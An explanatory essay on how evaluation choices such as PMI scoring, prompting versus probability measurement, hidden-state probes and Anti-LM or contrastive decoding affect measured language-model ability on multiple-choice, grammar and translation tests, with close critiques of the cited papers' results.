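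No rule scores best on every test, so an evaluator can raise a model's average by choosing a rule for each one. Across OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, GPT-3 averages 54.8% with raw probability, 58.3% with PMI and 62.7% with length normalisation. Taking the best result on each test gives 69.6%. These differences are too large to be mostly luck, and they would probably recur on new questions from the same tests. But the evaluator needs the answer key to learn which rule suits each test, and so brings in information about how the test was written. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator has to fix the rule in advance or choose it on separate questions.

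### Does competition explain the gains?

PMI could succeed even if synonyms didn't cause the low scores. Holtzman and colleagues tried to test whether they did with COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher probability. They then reversed the sentences and compared how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options are now scored on the same text, so they no longer compete for probability, and the correct answer, "it was 3 AM", scores higher. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers that option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" stays at about −12 in the reversed one.

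On the reversed test, raw probability, length normalisation and PMI all gave identical scores. They had to, because the scored text is the same for both options, so dividing by its length or by its probability without the question can't change which option is chosen. Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless took the match as evidence that competition had been lowering the first two methods' scores.

Comparing raw scores before and after the reversal is more informative, because removing competition should raise them. For GPT-3 175B, the score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the score rose for four, stayed the same for one and fell for three. These results only weakly support the competition explanation, although the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

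*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper limit on how much competition can matter. Competing strings can take at most the probability not assigned to the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" would still win. Competition can therefore change the answer only when the remaining probability is at least as large as the leading option's lead over the runner-up.

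They then raised the total probability of the answer options by listing them in the prompt with letters, and checked whether accuracy rose too. They ran six models on three tests, including MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the MMLU results for two GPT-3 base models, davinci (175B) and the smaller curie, with one solved example in the prompt.

| Model and prompt | Total probability of the options | Questions where competition can't matter | Accuracy |
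|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, question only | 4.4% | 2.8% | 38.5% |
| Davinci, lettered options | 98.7% | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Curie, question only | 2.6% | 1.4% | 34.2% |
| Curie, lettered options | 98.5% | 78.8% | 26.4% |

Davinci gained less than three points when competition was nearly eliminated, and curie fell almost to chance. So moving probability onto the options isn't enough to raise a score. But this isn't a clean test of the competition hypothesis, because a lettered list also requires the model to link each letter to an answer. A small base model may lose more points on this than it gains from reduced competition. When the prompt contained only the question, competition could still have affected nearly every answer.

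PMI also doesn't work the way the competition explanation would suggest. It corrects for an answer's rarity whether or not the answer has synonyms, and it never adds the probability of "bathtub" to that of "whirlpool bath". Zhao and colleagues' example of a biased preference is "United States" over "Saint Lucia", which are different places. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that PMI introduces a new kind of competition, because an option that is a plausible answer to many questions gets a lower score on each of them. Output bias explains these cases more simply than competition between synonyms does.

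The gains from PMI are easy to reproduce. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it raised davinci's OpenBookQA score from 33.6% to 57.8% when the prompt gave the question without the answer options. But when the prompt listed the options, PMI usually lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models. Text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, fell from 63.8% to 54.0% on MMLU. They recommend using PMI without listed options for base models, and lettered options with raw probabilities for instruction-tuned models.

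Another of their results adds to the doubts about OpenBookQA. With lettered options and no examples, curie scored 24.0%, about chance, and davinci 31.2%. PMI raised them to 42.6% and 42.8%. On CommonsenseQA, the same procedure lowered davinci from 34.4% to 17.8% and left curie at 17.6%, both below chance. If PMI were uncovering hidden knowledge, davinci, the much larger model, should have scored clearly higher than curie on OpenBookQA, and CommonsenseQA should have shown some improvement too. The correction more likely just happens to suit OpenBookQA.

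### Asking about grammar or measuring it

Grammar tests avoid many of these problems by comparing two nearly identical sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Linguists call this a minimal pair. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The two sentences in a minimal pair have to express the same message and differ only in grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely people are to want to say it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with sentences about the moon. People on Earth talk about one moon far more often than about several, so an ungrammatical sentence about the moon can be more probable than a grammatical one about moons.

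An evaluator can also ask the model which sentence is correct. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether asking agrees with comparing probabilities. To measure a model's knowledge directly, they would give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". To ask, they would quote the same words and add a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered the question perfectly would give each word the same probability both times.

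"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" compared reading a model's probabilities directly with three ways of asking the model in a prompt. It tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging sentences singly or in pairs. Reading the probabilities generally did at least as well as asking. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its measured probabilities.

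Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer questions about grammar can't show that it lacks the grammar. Answering also requires the model to report on its own knowledge, and it may fail at that alone. Other researchers had used such failures to argue that GPT-3 and ChatGPT were poor models of human language. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) uses the same contrast between questions and probabilities to argue that added tasks hide what smaller models can do.

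Reading answers from probabilities requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted at a conference.

### The inarticulate gap in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison beyond English. They tested base and post-trained versions of six families of open models on MultiBLiMP, which has 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Post-training further trains a base model to follow instructions and match human preferences. They define the inarticulate gap as a post-trained model's accuracy when judged by sentence probabilities minus its accuracy when asked to reply "1" or "2". The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family, weighting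 each language equally.

| Post-trained model | Measured (%) | Asked (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |

Chance is 50%, so someone who only asked Llama 3 would conclude that it has learned very little grammar. The gap also depends on model size. For the seven languages with the most text on the web, it shrank from 22.8 points in the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the smallest model, to 3.8 points in the largest. For the 36 languages with the least text, it was 3.5 points in the smallest model and 4.7 in the largest. Even the largest Gemma 3 scored only 61.7% on these 36 languages by direct measurement, so the gap was small because the model had learned little about them,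 not because it could report what it had learned.

Gemma 4's gap turned negative because its measured score fell more than its asked score after post-training, so the gap may not mean that the model expresses more grammar than it has learned. The base version scored 85.6% when measured and 84.4% when asked. After post-training, the measured score was 9.5 points lower and the asked score only 2.1 points lower. Chen and Jumelet scored post-trained models inside their chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, and base models on plain text. Some of the fall in the measured score may come from this change of format, since an isolated sentence is unusual in a conversation.

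Direct measurement can also underestimate a model. Chen and Jumelet found that a short introduction in the test language, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", raised the average score of the post-trained models from 78.3% to 80.6%. The gain was largest for languages with little text on the web. The introduction contains no information about which sentence is correct, so the gain reflects ability the models already had.

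The benchmark tests only agreement, mostly between subjects and verbs. Chen and Jumelet also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and letting a model reason before it replies might close more of the gap.

### What probes add

Some researchers look for knowledge in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output. They train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict the correct answer from these numbers. A probe can reveal information that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

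Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probes with answers on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, so always choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. For each sentence, Lu and colleagues made three measurements:

- behaviour, which is whether the model finds the right name more probable after a question or a request to choose a paraphrase;
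- output-layer readout, which passes the hidden states of each layer through the model's own output layer and takes the best layer;
- the accuracy of the best probe.

In all 14 conditions (seven models, each prompted in two ways), the probe scored at least as high as the models' own answers, and it scored 21 points higher on average. The gap was largest for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B on "promised" sentences, where the model answered 25.0% of the questions correctly, while output-layer readout reached 66.7% and the probe 90.3%. Lu and colleagues conclude that models often encode who is meant to leave but fail to use this information in their answers.

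The comparison favours the probe because Lu and colleagues report the best probe's score across all layers and five combinations of word positions, but average the two behavioural scores. With only 48 sentences, the best of 20 independent probes that had learned nothing would score about 63% by luck. The best probe for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B scored 60.4%, and the one for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored 62.5%, so neither is good evidence of hidden knowledge.

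A probe may also detect something simpler than the knowledge being tested. In these sentences, the verb determines the answer, and all eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb. A probe could learn that one verb goes with the first name and another with the second, even if the model never computes who leaves. Lu and colleagues checked for this by testing probes on verbs left out of their training. For the "promised" type, only the probes for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, still did well. For the six smaller models, accuracy fell by 30 points or more. The 65-point gap in Qwen3-0.6B is therefore poor evidence that the model had computed the answer.

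For Qwen3-14B, the probe evidence is sound, but much of the gap between the probe and the model's answers disappears with a better prompt. On "promised" sentences, the model chose the right paraphrase 58.3% of the time, against 100% for the probe. Lu and colleagues also ran two forced-choice versions, averaging over both orders of the options, and the model got 93.8% and 95.8% of these sentences right. They used this check to rule out option order as the cause of the gap, which is reasonable for Qwen3-0.6B, whose scores stayed low. For the 14B model, the result suggests an ordinary elicitation gap that an evaluator can close without examining the model's internals.

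Even an accurate probe can overstate what a model uses, because information can be present in the hidden states without affecting the output. Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states along the direction the probe had found, but this corrected none of the model's wrong answers. Copying in hidden states from another sentence did help, and the gain was up to 37 points larger if the model had answered that other sentence correctly. But the effect was strongest ten layers after the one where the probe worked best. The model does use some information about who leaves, but apparently not in the form the probe detects.

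A probe for grammaticality has a similar problem, since it might only detect which sentences are more probable. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) proposes checking this by training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probe had been relying on probability, it should then fail to recognise grammaticality in new sentences.

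Training a probe also adds knowledge of the task, so its score can't count towards an elicitation gap as PMI or a better prompt can. This matters for *Structured but Silent*, in which Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap outside grammar. They sorted user requests into eight classes by whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it changes something in the world. Probes on four models of seven to nine billion parameters identified the exact class for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The same models did much worse when asked to name the class.

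On requests with misleading wording, the probes beat classifiers built on words or sentence embeddings by about 20 points or more, so they weren't just reacting to keywords. But Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests and gave the models only four examples in the prompt. Some of the gap between the probes and the models' prompted answers may therefore exist because the probes had learned the class definitions better.

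## The Anti-LM experiment: subtracting the pull of the source language

BLOOM often answers in English when asked for Hindi. Output in a language other than the one requested is called off-target, and adding a solved example to the prompt mostly fixes it. In *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation*, Sia, DeLucia and Duh (2023) looked for a fix that needs no example and changes only the decoding rule. They raised some scores by more than 20 BLEU points and concluded that the "true zero-shot capabilities of GPT-style models may be under-reported".

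Sia and colleagues attribute the low scores to source-language dominance. In a typical zero-shot prompt, both the instruction and the sentence to translate are in the source language, so a model that continues text tends to stay in that language, either repeating the sentence or adding another one. They expected this tendency to be strongest at the start of the output and to weaken once the model has written a few words in the target language.

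### The subtraction

Contrastive decoding subtracts a second set of log-probabilities, standing for an unwanted tendency, from the model's own. In Anti-LM decoding, the unwanted tendency is whatever the model would write after the source sentence if nobody had asked for a translation. Let u be the instruction, x the source sentence and yₜ the token at position t of the output. The decoder scores each candidate token by

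log p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x, u) − γᵗ log p(y₁ | x), with γ = 0.3.

The first term is the model's ordinary log-probability. The evaluator gets the second by giving the model only the source sentence and recording each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. Given only an English sentence, the model is likely to write more English or end the text.

Suppose the model has to translate "In summer, you'll need to watch out for mosquitoes" into French. A copy of the sentence would begin with "In" and a translation with "En". The probabilities below are invented.

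| First token | Probability after the full prompt | Log | Probability after the sentence alone | Log | Score with 0.3 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.02 |
| end of text | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.72 |
| En | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.38 |

Greedy decoding would pick "In" and start copying the English. After the subtraction, "En" has the highest score by a wide margin, because the model assigns very low probability to a French word after an English sentence. The subtraction also lowers the end-of-text token's score relative to "En", which turns out to be very important.

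The subtracted list doesn't depend on what the model has written so far, so the evaluator computes it once per sentence and reuses it at every position. This takes one extra run of the model per sentence, while other contrastive methods need one for each output token. The list also contains no predictions made after French words, so subtracting it can't penalise a French word for being a natural continuation of the translation.

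By the tenth word, however, what might have followed the English sentence no longer matters. The weight γᵗ therefore shrinks quickly, from 0.3 for the first token to 0.09 for the second and under 0.03 for the third. After that, the decoder uses almost exactly the model's own probabilities.

The idea of penalising mainly the first words is older. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" so often. They subtracted the log-probability that a reply would have without the user's message, a term they called an anti-language model. But this penalised fluent sentences as well as dull ones, and the grammar tended to break down late in the reply. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest.

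Li and colleagues found that a gradual decay worked no better than a sharp cut-off. Sia and colleagues tried four decay curves and found that the shape made little difference. Averaged over six models and three languages, three of the curves scored 25.1 BLEU, compared with 22.7 for default decoding. The fourth, a logistic curve that keeps the weight close to 0.3 for the first few tokens, scored 24.4.

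### Two PMI rules for comparison

Sia and colleagues compared Anti-LM with two rules based on pointwise mutual information, the correction that Holtzman and colleagues had used for multiple-choice answers. In translation, the decoder applies it token by token:

- PMI(u) subtracts α log p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, u), so it penalises words that would be probable without the source sentence.
- PMI(x) subtracts α log p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x), so it penalises words that would be probable without the instruction.

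PMI(x) is a form of context-aware decoding, which *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced to make a model rely on a document in its prompt instead of its prior knowledge. α was 0.1 for both rules, and the evaluator has to recompute the subtracted term after every token.

At the first token, PMI(x) and Anti-LM subtract the same log-probabilities, and only the weights differ. In the example above, a weight of 0.1 would still put "En" ahead of "In", but by 0.15 instead of 1.40. Once the model has written "En été, il", PMI(x) subtracts the log-probabilities of what would follow the English sentence and those French words. Much of that is good French, so the rule penalises words the translation needs. A large α would therefore damage the translation, but a small one does little at the first token, where the help is needed. Anti-LM can use a larger weight at the start because the weight soon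 fades. A PMI rule with the same fading weight would have been a useful comparison, but Sia and colleagues don't report one.

The experiment included a control, Anti-LM(u), which subtracts the model's prediction of what would follow the instruction rather than what would follow the source sentence. From here on, Anti-LM(x) is the main method.

### Six models, three languages

The experiment used two sizes each of XGLM and BLOOM, together with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. XGLM is a multilingual base model from Meta, which trained the 7.5B version on 500 billion tokens in 30 languages, according to *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning* (2023). As far as Sia and colleagues could tell, none of the models had been trained on collections of sentences paired with their translations.

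Each model translated the Flores-101 sentences between English and French, German or Portuguese, in both directions, with greedy decoding and with beam search of width five. Sia and colleagues chose γ and α from six values each, using development sentences from English to Portuguese only, and kept the same values everywhere else, so the gains in the other directions can't come from tuning on those directions. They left out OPT, which translated too badly, and an instruction-tuned BLOOM, which scored a suspicious 60 BLEU, perhaps because it had been trained on the test data. An early draft also covered GPT-Neo, which gained a lot under greedy decoding but had mixed results with beam search.

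The table gives average BLEU scores for translation out of English, calculated from the paper's full results. Each row for a model family averages scores across two models and three languages.

| Models | Search | Default | PMI(u) | PMI(x) | Anti-LM(u) | Anti-LM(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | greedy | 14.6 | 19.3 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| XGLM | beam | 9.5 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
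| BLOOM | greedy | 21.5 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| BLOOM | beam | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | greedy | 31.3 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| Llama 2 | beam | 32.1 | 30.2 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| All | greedy | 22.5 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| All | beam | 21.9 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

Anti-LM beat default decoding in 32 of the 36 settings, by an average of 2.6 points with greedy decoding and 5.5 with beam search. But XGLM accounted for 75% of the total greedy gain and 86% of the beam gain. The PMI rules helped under greedy decoding but did not help on average with beam search, where they lowered the scores of both BLOOM and Llama 2.

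One of BLOOM's scores with greedy decoding is probably wrong. BLOOM 7B's default score from English to German is 3.1 in the main results but 7.3 in the comparison of decay curves. The second figure is more plausible, because nearly every other score agrees between the two tables to within 0.2 points and the same model scored 7.8 with beam search. If 7.3 is correct, Anti-LM gained 0.7 points on this language pair instead of 4.9, and BLOOM's average gain with greedy decoding falls from 1.8 points to 1.1.

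Gains were larger when translating into English, averaging 6.0 points with greedy decoding and 7.1 with beam search. The largest was for XGLM 7.5B, which rose from 7.8 to 39.0 when translating from Portuguese with beam search. One row of these results is unreliable. Sia and colleagues reported a score of 23.6 for XGLM 2.9B from German with default greedy decoding in their first version, from November 2023, but 5.3 in the June 2024 version, and they don't explain the change. The gain from Anti-LM under greedy decoding was 1.9 points in both versions.

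### Why XGLM collapsed under beam search

XGLM 7.5B shows the effect most clearly when it translates from English to Portuguese.

| Decoding rule | Greedy BLEU | Beam BLEU | Empty outputs, greedy | Empty outputs, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14.4 | 3.7 | 33.2% | 63.4% |
| PMI(u) | 24.1 | 14.2 | 7.0% | 30.6% |
| PMI(x) | 21.4 | 10.2 | 13.4% | 41.1% |
| Anti-LM(u) | 25.4 | 26.8 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
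| Anti-LM(x) | 24.7 | 27.0 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

With default decoding, searching for more probable translations cut the score from 14.4 to 3.7, because the model returned an empty output for almost two thirds of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne had found the same preference for empty outputs in dedicated translation networks. In an example from *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), the empty translation has a log-probability of −8.94, and each word of a real translation lowers its log-probability by about 0.40, so the empty translation is more probable than any real one longer than 22 words.

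Greedy decoding produces an empty output only if ending the text is the most probable first step. Beam search of width five can keep the empty string if it is among the top five options, then compare it with finished translations, whose probability falls with each token. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the empty string was too improbable at the first step to stay in the beam, and even a width of ten produced no empty outputs. XGLM must give the empty string far more probability, since ending the text was the most probable first step for a third of the sentences.

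BLEU exaggerates the damage from empty outputs because it multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c), when the total length c of the outputs is less than the total length r of the references. If 63.4% of the outputs are empty and the rest have the right length, r/c is about 2.7, and a model that translates the remaining 37% of the sentences well keeps only 18% of its score.

This allows an estimate of how much of XGLM's loss came from empty outputs alone. If the non-empty outputs under default decoding were as good as the Anti-LM translations, and sentence length did not affect which outputs were empty, then the expected default score for XGLM 7.5B would be the Anti-LM score multiplied by the brevity penalty.

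| From English to | Search | Anti-LM score | Expected default score | Actual default score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | greedy | 26.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| Portuguese | greedy | 24.7 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| German | greedy | 17.8 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| French | beam | 28.2 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| Portuguese | beam | 27.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| German | beam | 18.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The greedy estimates are all within 0.6 points of the actual scores. The beam search estimates are somewhat too high, as expected if longer sentences were more likely to produce empty outputs. So nearly all of XGLM 7.5B's gain came from reducing the number of empty outputs.

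The COMET scores are consistent with this. Sia and colleagues note that an empty output scores about 34 out of 100. With beam search from English to Portuguese, Anti-LM raised the score from 45.7 to 77.8. If 63.4% of the default outputs scored 34 and the rest scored 78, the default average would be about 50, close to the actual 45.7.

### Empty outputs or English ones?

Sia and colleagues count an output as a failure to translate if it is empty or in the source language, and they say that source-language outputs are the most common kind. Their counts for XGLM don't support this. The table averages the three directions out of English under default decoding.

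| Model | Failures, greedy | Empty, greedy | Failures, beam | Empty, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 2.9B | 30% | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 33% | 26% | 62% | 53% |
| BLOOM 3B | 30% | 2% | 40% | 1% |
| BLOOM 7B | 13% | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

About four fifths of XGLM 7.5B's failures were empty outputs, which a pull towards English doesn't obviously explain. Anti-LM may have worked on XGLM mainly because the text is likely to end after a complete sentence, so the subtraction lowers the end-of-text token's score relative to French or Portuguese words. The control also suggests this, since subtracting XGLM's predictions for what follows the instruction worked almost as well as subtracting its predictions for what follows the source sentence.

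A simpler test would be to forbid empty outputs without otherwise changing the probabilities. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes exact searches in which the most probable output was often good once the search excluded outputs of the wrong length. But when Stahlberg and Byrne set a low minimum length, many of the translations were only slightly longer than the minimum. Sia and colleagues don't report such a test, so we don't know how much of XGLM's gain a minimum length would have produced.

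BLOOM's results are better evidence for source-language dominance. Few of its failures were empty, so most must have been in English. The effect seems strongest in translation into English, where Sia and colleagues wrote the whole prompt in the source language, for example "Traduire du français vers l'anglais", followed by labels in French. The two BLOOM models averaged 21.3 when translating from French and Portuguese with default greedy decoding, and 35.6 with Anti-LM(x). Empty outputs probably don't explain the low default average, because beam search would have produced more of them, yet it raised that average to 26.7. The choice of subtracted text also mattered, since Anti-LM(u) averaged 26.5 with greedy decoding, about nine points less than Anti-LM(x). Sia and colleagues don't report counts of output languages for these directions, so some of BLOOM's low scores may instead come from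 text it added after a good translation.

Anti-LM can push a model out of English, but it can't make up for missing knowledge of the target language. BLOOM's developers didn't collect German training data, and from English to German, Anti-LM raised BLOOM 3B's greedy BLEU score only from 3.3 to 4.6, while its COMET score fell from 53.4 to 47.0. Repeating the source sentence scores about 70 on COMET, so replacing English copies with bad German would lower the score.

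Sia and colleagues also report that Anti-LM helped only when the instruction was in the source language. This fits their hypothesis, because an instruction in the target language would already pull the output toward that language. An evaluator might therefore get some of the same improvement by translating the instruction. Sia and colleagues give no scores for that alternative, but the default they tested is realistic, because English instructions are the usual choice for translation out of English.

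### Sentences that were already translated

If Anti-LM made models better at choosing words, it should also improve sentences they had already managed to translate. Sia and colleagues compared it with default decoding only on these sentences, counting a sentence as better or worse if its BLEU score changed by at least five points.

| Model | Better, greedy | Worse, greedy | Better, beam | Worse, beam |
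|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 2.9B | 12% | 12% | 22% | 23% |
| XGLM 7.5B | 8% | 8% | 20% | 22% |
| BLOOM 3B | 7% | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| BLOOM 7B | 5% | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8% | 8% | 20% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The other improvements and losses cancel out, so the overall gains come from fixing failures. This supports the claim of an elicitation gap. The method didn't change the weights or add any knowledge of French or Portuguese, yet the model translated sentences for which it had previously returned nothing, so it must already have been able to translate them. But the result doesn't show that these models translate any given sentence better than people had thought.

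Llama 2 7B had few failures to fix and gained little. With greedy decoding, its score went from 37.2 to 36.6 into French, from 35.7 to 35.6 into Portuguese, and stayed at 25.5 into German. With beam search, it gained 0.6, 0.5 and 1.6 points respectively. The only large change was from Portuguese to English with greedy decoding, where its score rose from 38.4 to 44.0. The most probable output may still be empty for many of its prompts, as Yoshida and colleagues found for the earlier LLaMA-7B with exact search. But a beam of width five almost never found the empty output, and at most 0.2% of Llama 2 7B's default outputs were empty. The conclusion about "GPT-style models" in general is therefore too broad. It holds for XGLM, and for BLOOM into English, but the default scores for Llama 2 7B, the strongest model in the experiment, were about right.

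The subtraction may also do harm, because it penalises tokens that are likely after the source sentence, which can include names that belong in the translation unchanged. Sia and colleagues measured the share of people, places and organisations in each sentence that went missing. For XGLM 7.5B into Portuguese with greedy decoding, the share fell from 48% to 19%, simply because fewer outputs were empty. For BLOOM, it rose in all twelve settings out of English, for example from 9% to 13% for the 7B model into French with beam search. Part of the rise may be harmless, because an output that copies the English sentence keeps every name and so scores well on this measure.

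The published count of empty outputs contains an error that affects some of this analysis. It lists 46% of XGLM 7.5B's greedy Anti-LM outputs from English to French as empty, up from 14% under default decoding, although the BLEU score rose from 21.7 to 26.0. These figures can't describe the same outputs. If 46% were empty and scored 34 on COMET, the rest would have to average 110, above the maximum of 100, to produce the reported 75.4. The smaller XGLM's count has the same problem for English to French. With a different prompt, neither model had any empty outputs for this language pair, so the count probably comes from a faulty run. The default figures used above look sound, since they predict the BLEU scores well.

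### A better prompt, and examples

Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about a masterful translator had greatly raised GPT-3's zero-shot score. Sia and colleagues used that sentence as the instruction when they repeated the experiment with translation from English. These are the average BLEU scores with beam search.

| Models | Basic prompt, default | Basic prompt, Anti-LM | Masterful translator, default | Masterful translator, Anti-LM |
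|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 9.5 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 24.5 |
| BLOOM | 24.0 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 26.9 |
| Llama 2 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 33.1 |

For BLOOM, the better prompt with default decoding beat Anti-LM with the basic prompt, and adding Anti-LM to the better prompt gained only another half point. From English to French, BLOOM 7B's score rose from 34.6 to 39.1 with the better prompt alone, and adding Anti-LM lowered it to 38.6. The gains from the two changes mostly overlapped, as the gains from calibration and better prompts had on multiple-choice tests.

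The prompt didn't reduce XGLM's empty outputs, and Anti-LM was as necessary as before. Adding the sentence didn't lower the probability the model assigned to ending the text there.

Sia and colleagues state that Anti-LM gained more with the masterful prompt than with the basic one, on average 2.52 against 0.55 points with greedy decoding and 5.53 against 4.77 with beam search. Their detailed results match the figures for the masterful prompt but give gains of 2.6 (greedy) and 5.5 (beam search) for the basic one, so the gain was about the same with both prompts.

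Anti-LM helped less when the prompt contained solved examples. Sia and colleagues didn't tune it for that case or test it thoroughly, but they note that models given examples seldom fail to translate. With examples, beam search doesn't always harm XGLM either. Yang (2023), in *Multilingual Models in Neural Machine Translation*, gave XGLM 7.5B between 2 and 32 examples and had it translate German news into English. Beam search scored 1.2 to 1.9 BLEU points higher than greedy decoding in every case. Yang used a beam of only two, and German to English was also the direction in which beam search hurt XGLM 7.5B least zero-shot, lowering its score from 32.3 to 29.3. Still, the collapse seems to require a prompt that leaves a substantial chance of the model writing nothing.

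Examples in the prompt probably recover more translation ability than Anti-LM does. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), which introduced XGLM, reports scores of 36.0 from English to French and 27.6 from English to German for the 7.5B model, against 28.2 and 18.5 with Anti-LM and beam search. The comparison is rough because, as *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (2022) notes, the XGLM figures use 32 examples and a variant of BLEU that splits text into subword pieces, which can change the score for the same translation.

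If models fail mainly at the first few words, supplying those words should work as well as subtracting the wrong ones. Tran and Utiyama (2025), in *Enhanced Zero-Shot Machine Translation via Fixed Prefix Pair Bootstrapping*, did this with a single phrase from a dictionary. To translate into Italian, they put "As a result" before every English sentence and started every translation with "Di conseguenza". They tested four base models on four languages and scored the translations with chrF++, which counts the character and word sequences shared with a reference translation. The average score rose in every language, with the smallest gain in Vietnamese (2.9 points) and the largest in Irish (6.4).

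The prefix even helped Llama 2 7B, whose score for translation into Portuguese rose from 58.4 to 61.6. Tran and Utiyama's zero-shot prompt was an ordinary English sentence asking for the translation, and for some Italian requests the model replied in English that it wasn't sure how to translate a word. It had rarely failed with Sia and colleagues' labelled prompt. So whether Llama 2 has an elicitation gap in translation depends partly on which prompt counts as the default.

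## Answers in the wrong language: from Llama 2 to current multilingual models

Anti-LM did little for Llama 2 because the model rarely failed to translate with Sia and colleagues' labelled prompt. Its chat versions failed often when given an ordinary instruction. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) asked Llama 2 Chat to translate English sentences into German, and its output was very commonly in English. Newer models seldom do this when the requested language is a major one, but they still do it in long tasks and in languages with little training text. They mostly switch to English, whatever the source language.

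### Subtracting the wrong instruction

Sennrich and colleagues designed two decoding rules, originally for dedicated translation networks. Source-contrastive decoding targets hallucinations, which are outputs unrelated to the source sentence. Such an output should be about as probable after some other sentence, so the decoder subtracts the probabilities the model gives after an unrelated one. Language-contrastive decoding keeps the source sentence but changes the instruction to name a wrong language. It scores each candidate token yₜ by

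log [ p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x, L) − λ p(yₜ | y₍before t₎, x, L′) ]

where x is the source sentence, L the requested language, L′ the wrong one and λ the weight of the penalty. For source-contrastive decoding, the second term keeps L and replaces x with the unrelated sentence.

Anti-LM subtracts log-probabilities, but these rules subtract probabilities before taking the log, so the subtraction can only lower a token's score. As an invented example, suppose a model asked for German gives "The" a probability of 0.55 and "Der" 0.40, and the same model asked for English gives them 0.95 and 0.01. With λ = 0.3, "Der" is left with 0.397 and "The" with 0.265, so "Der" is preferred. Later in the sentence, the right token may be the name "Berlin", with a probability of 0.90 after either instruction. It is left with 0.45 at λ = 0.5 but only 0.09 at λ = 0.9, which ranks it below any purely German word that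 had 0.10. A heavy penalty should therefore damage names, numbers and anything else the two languages share.

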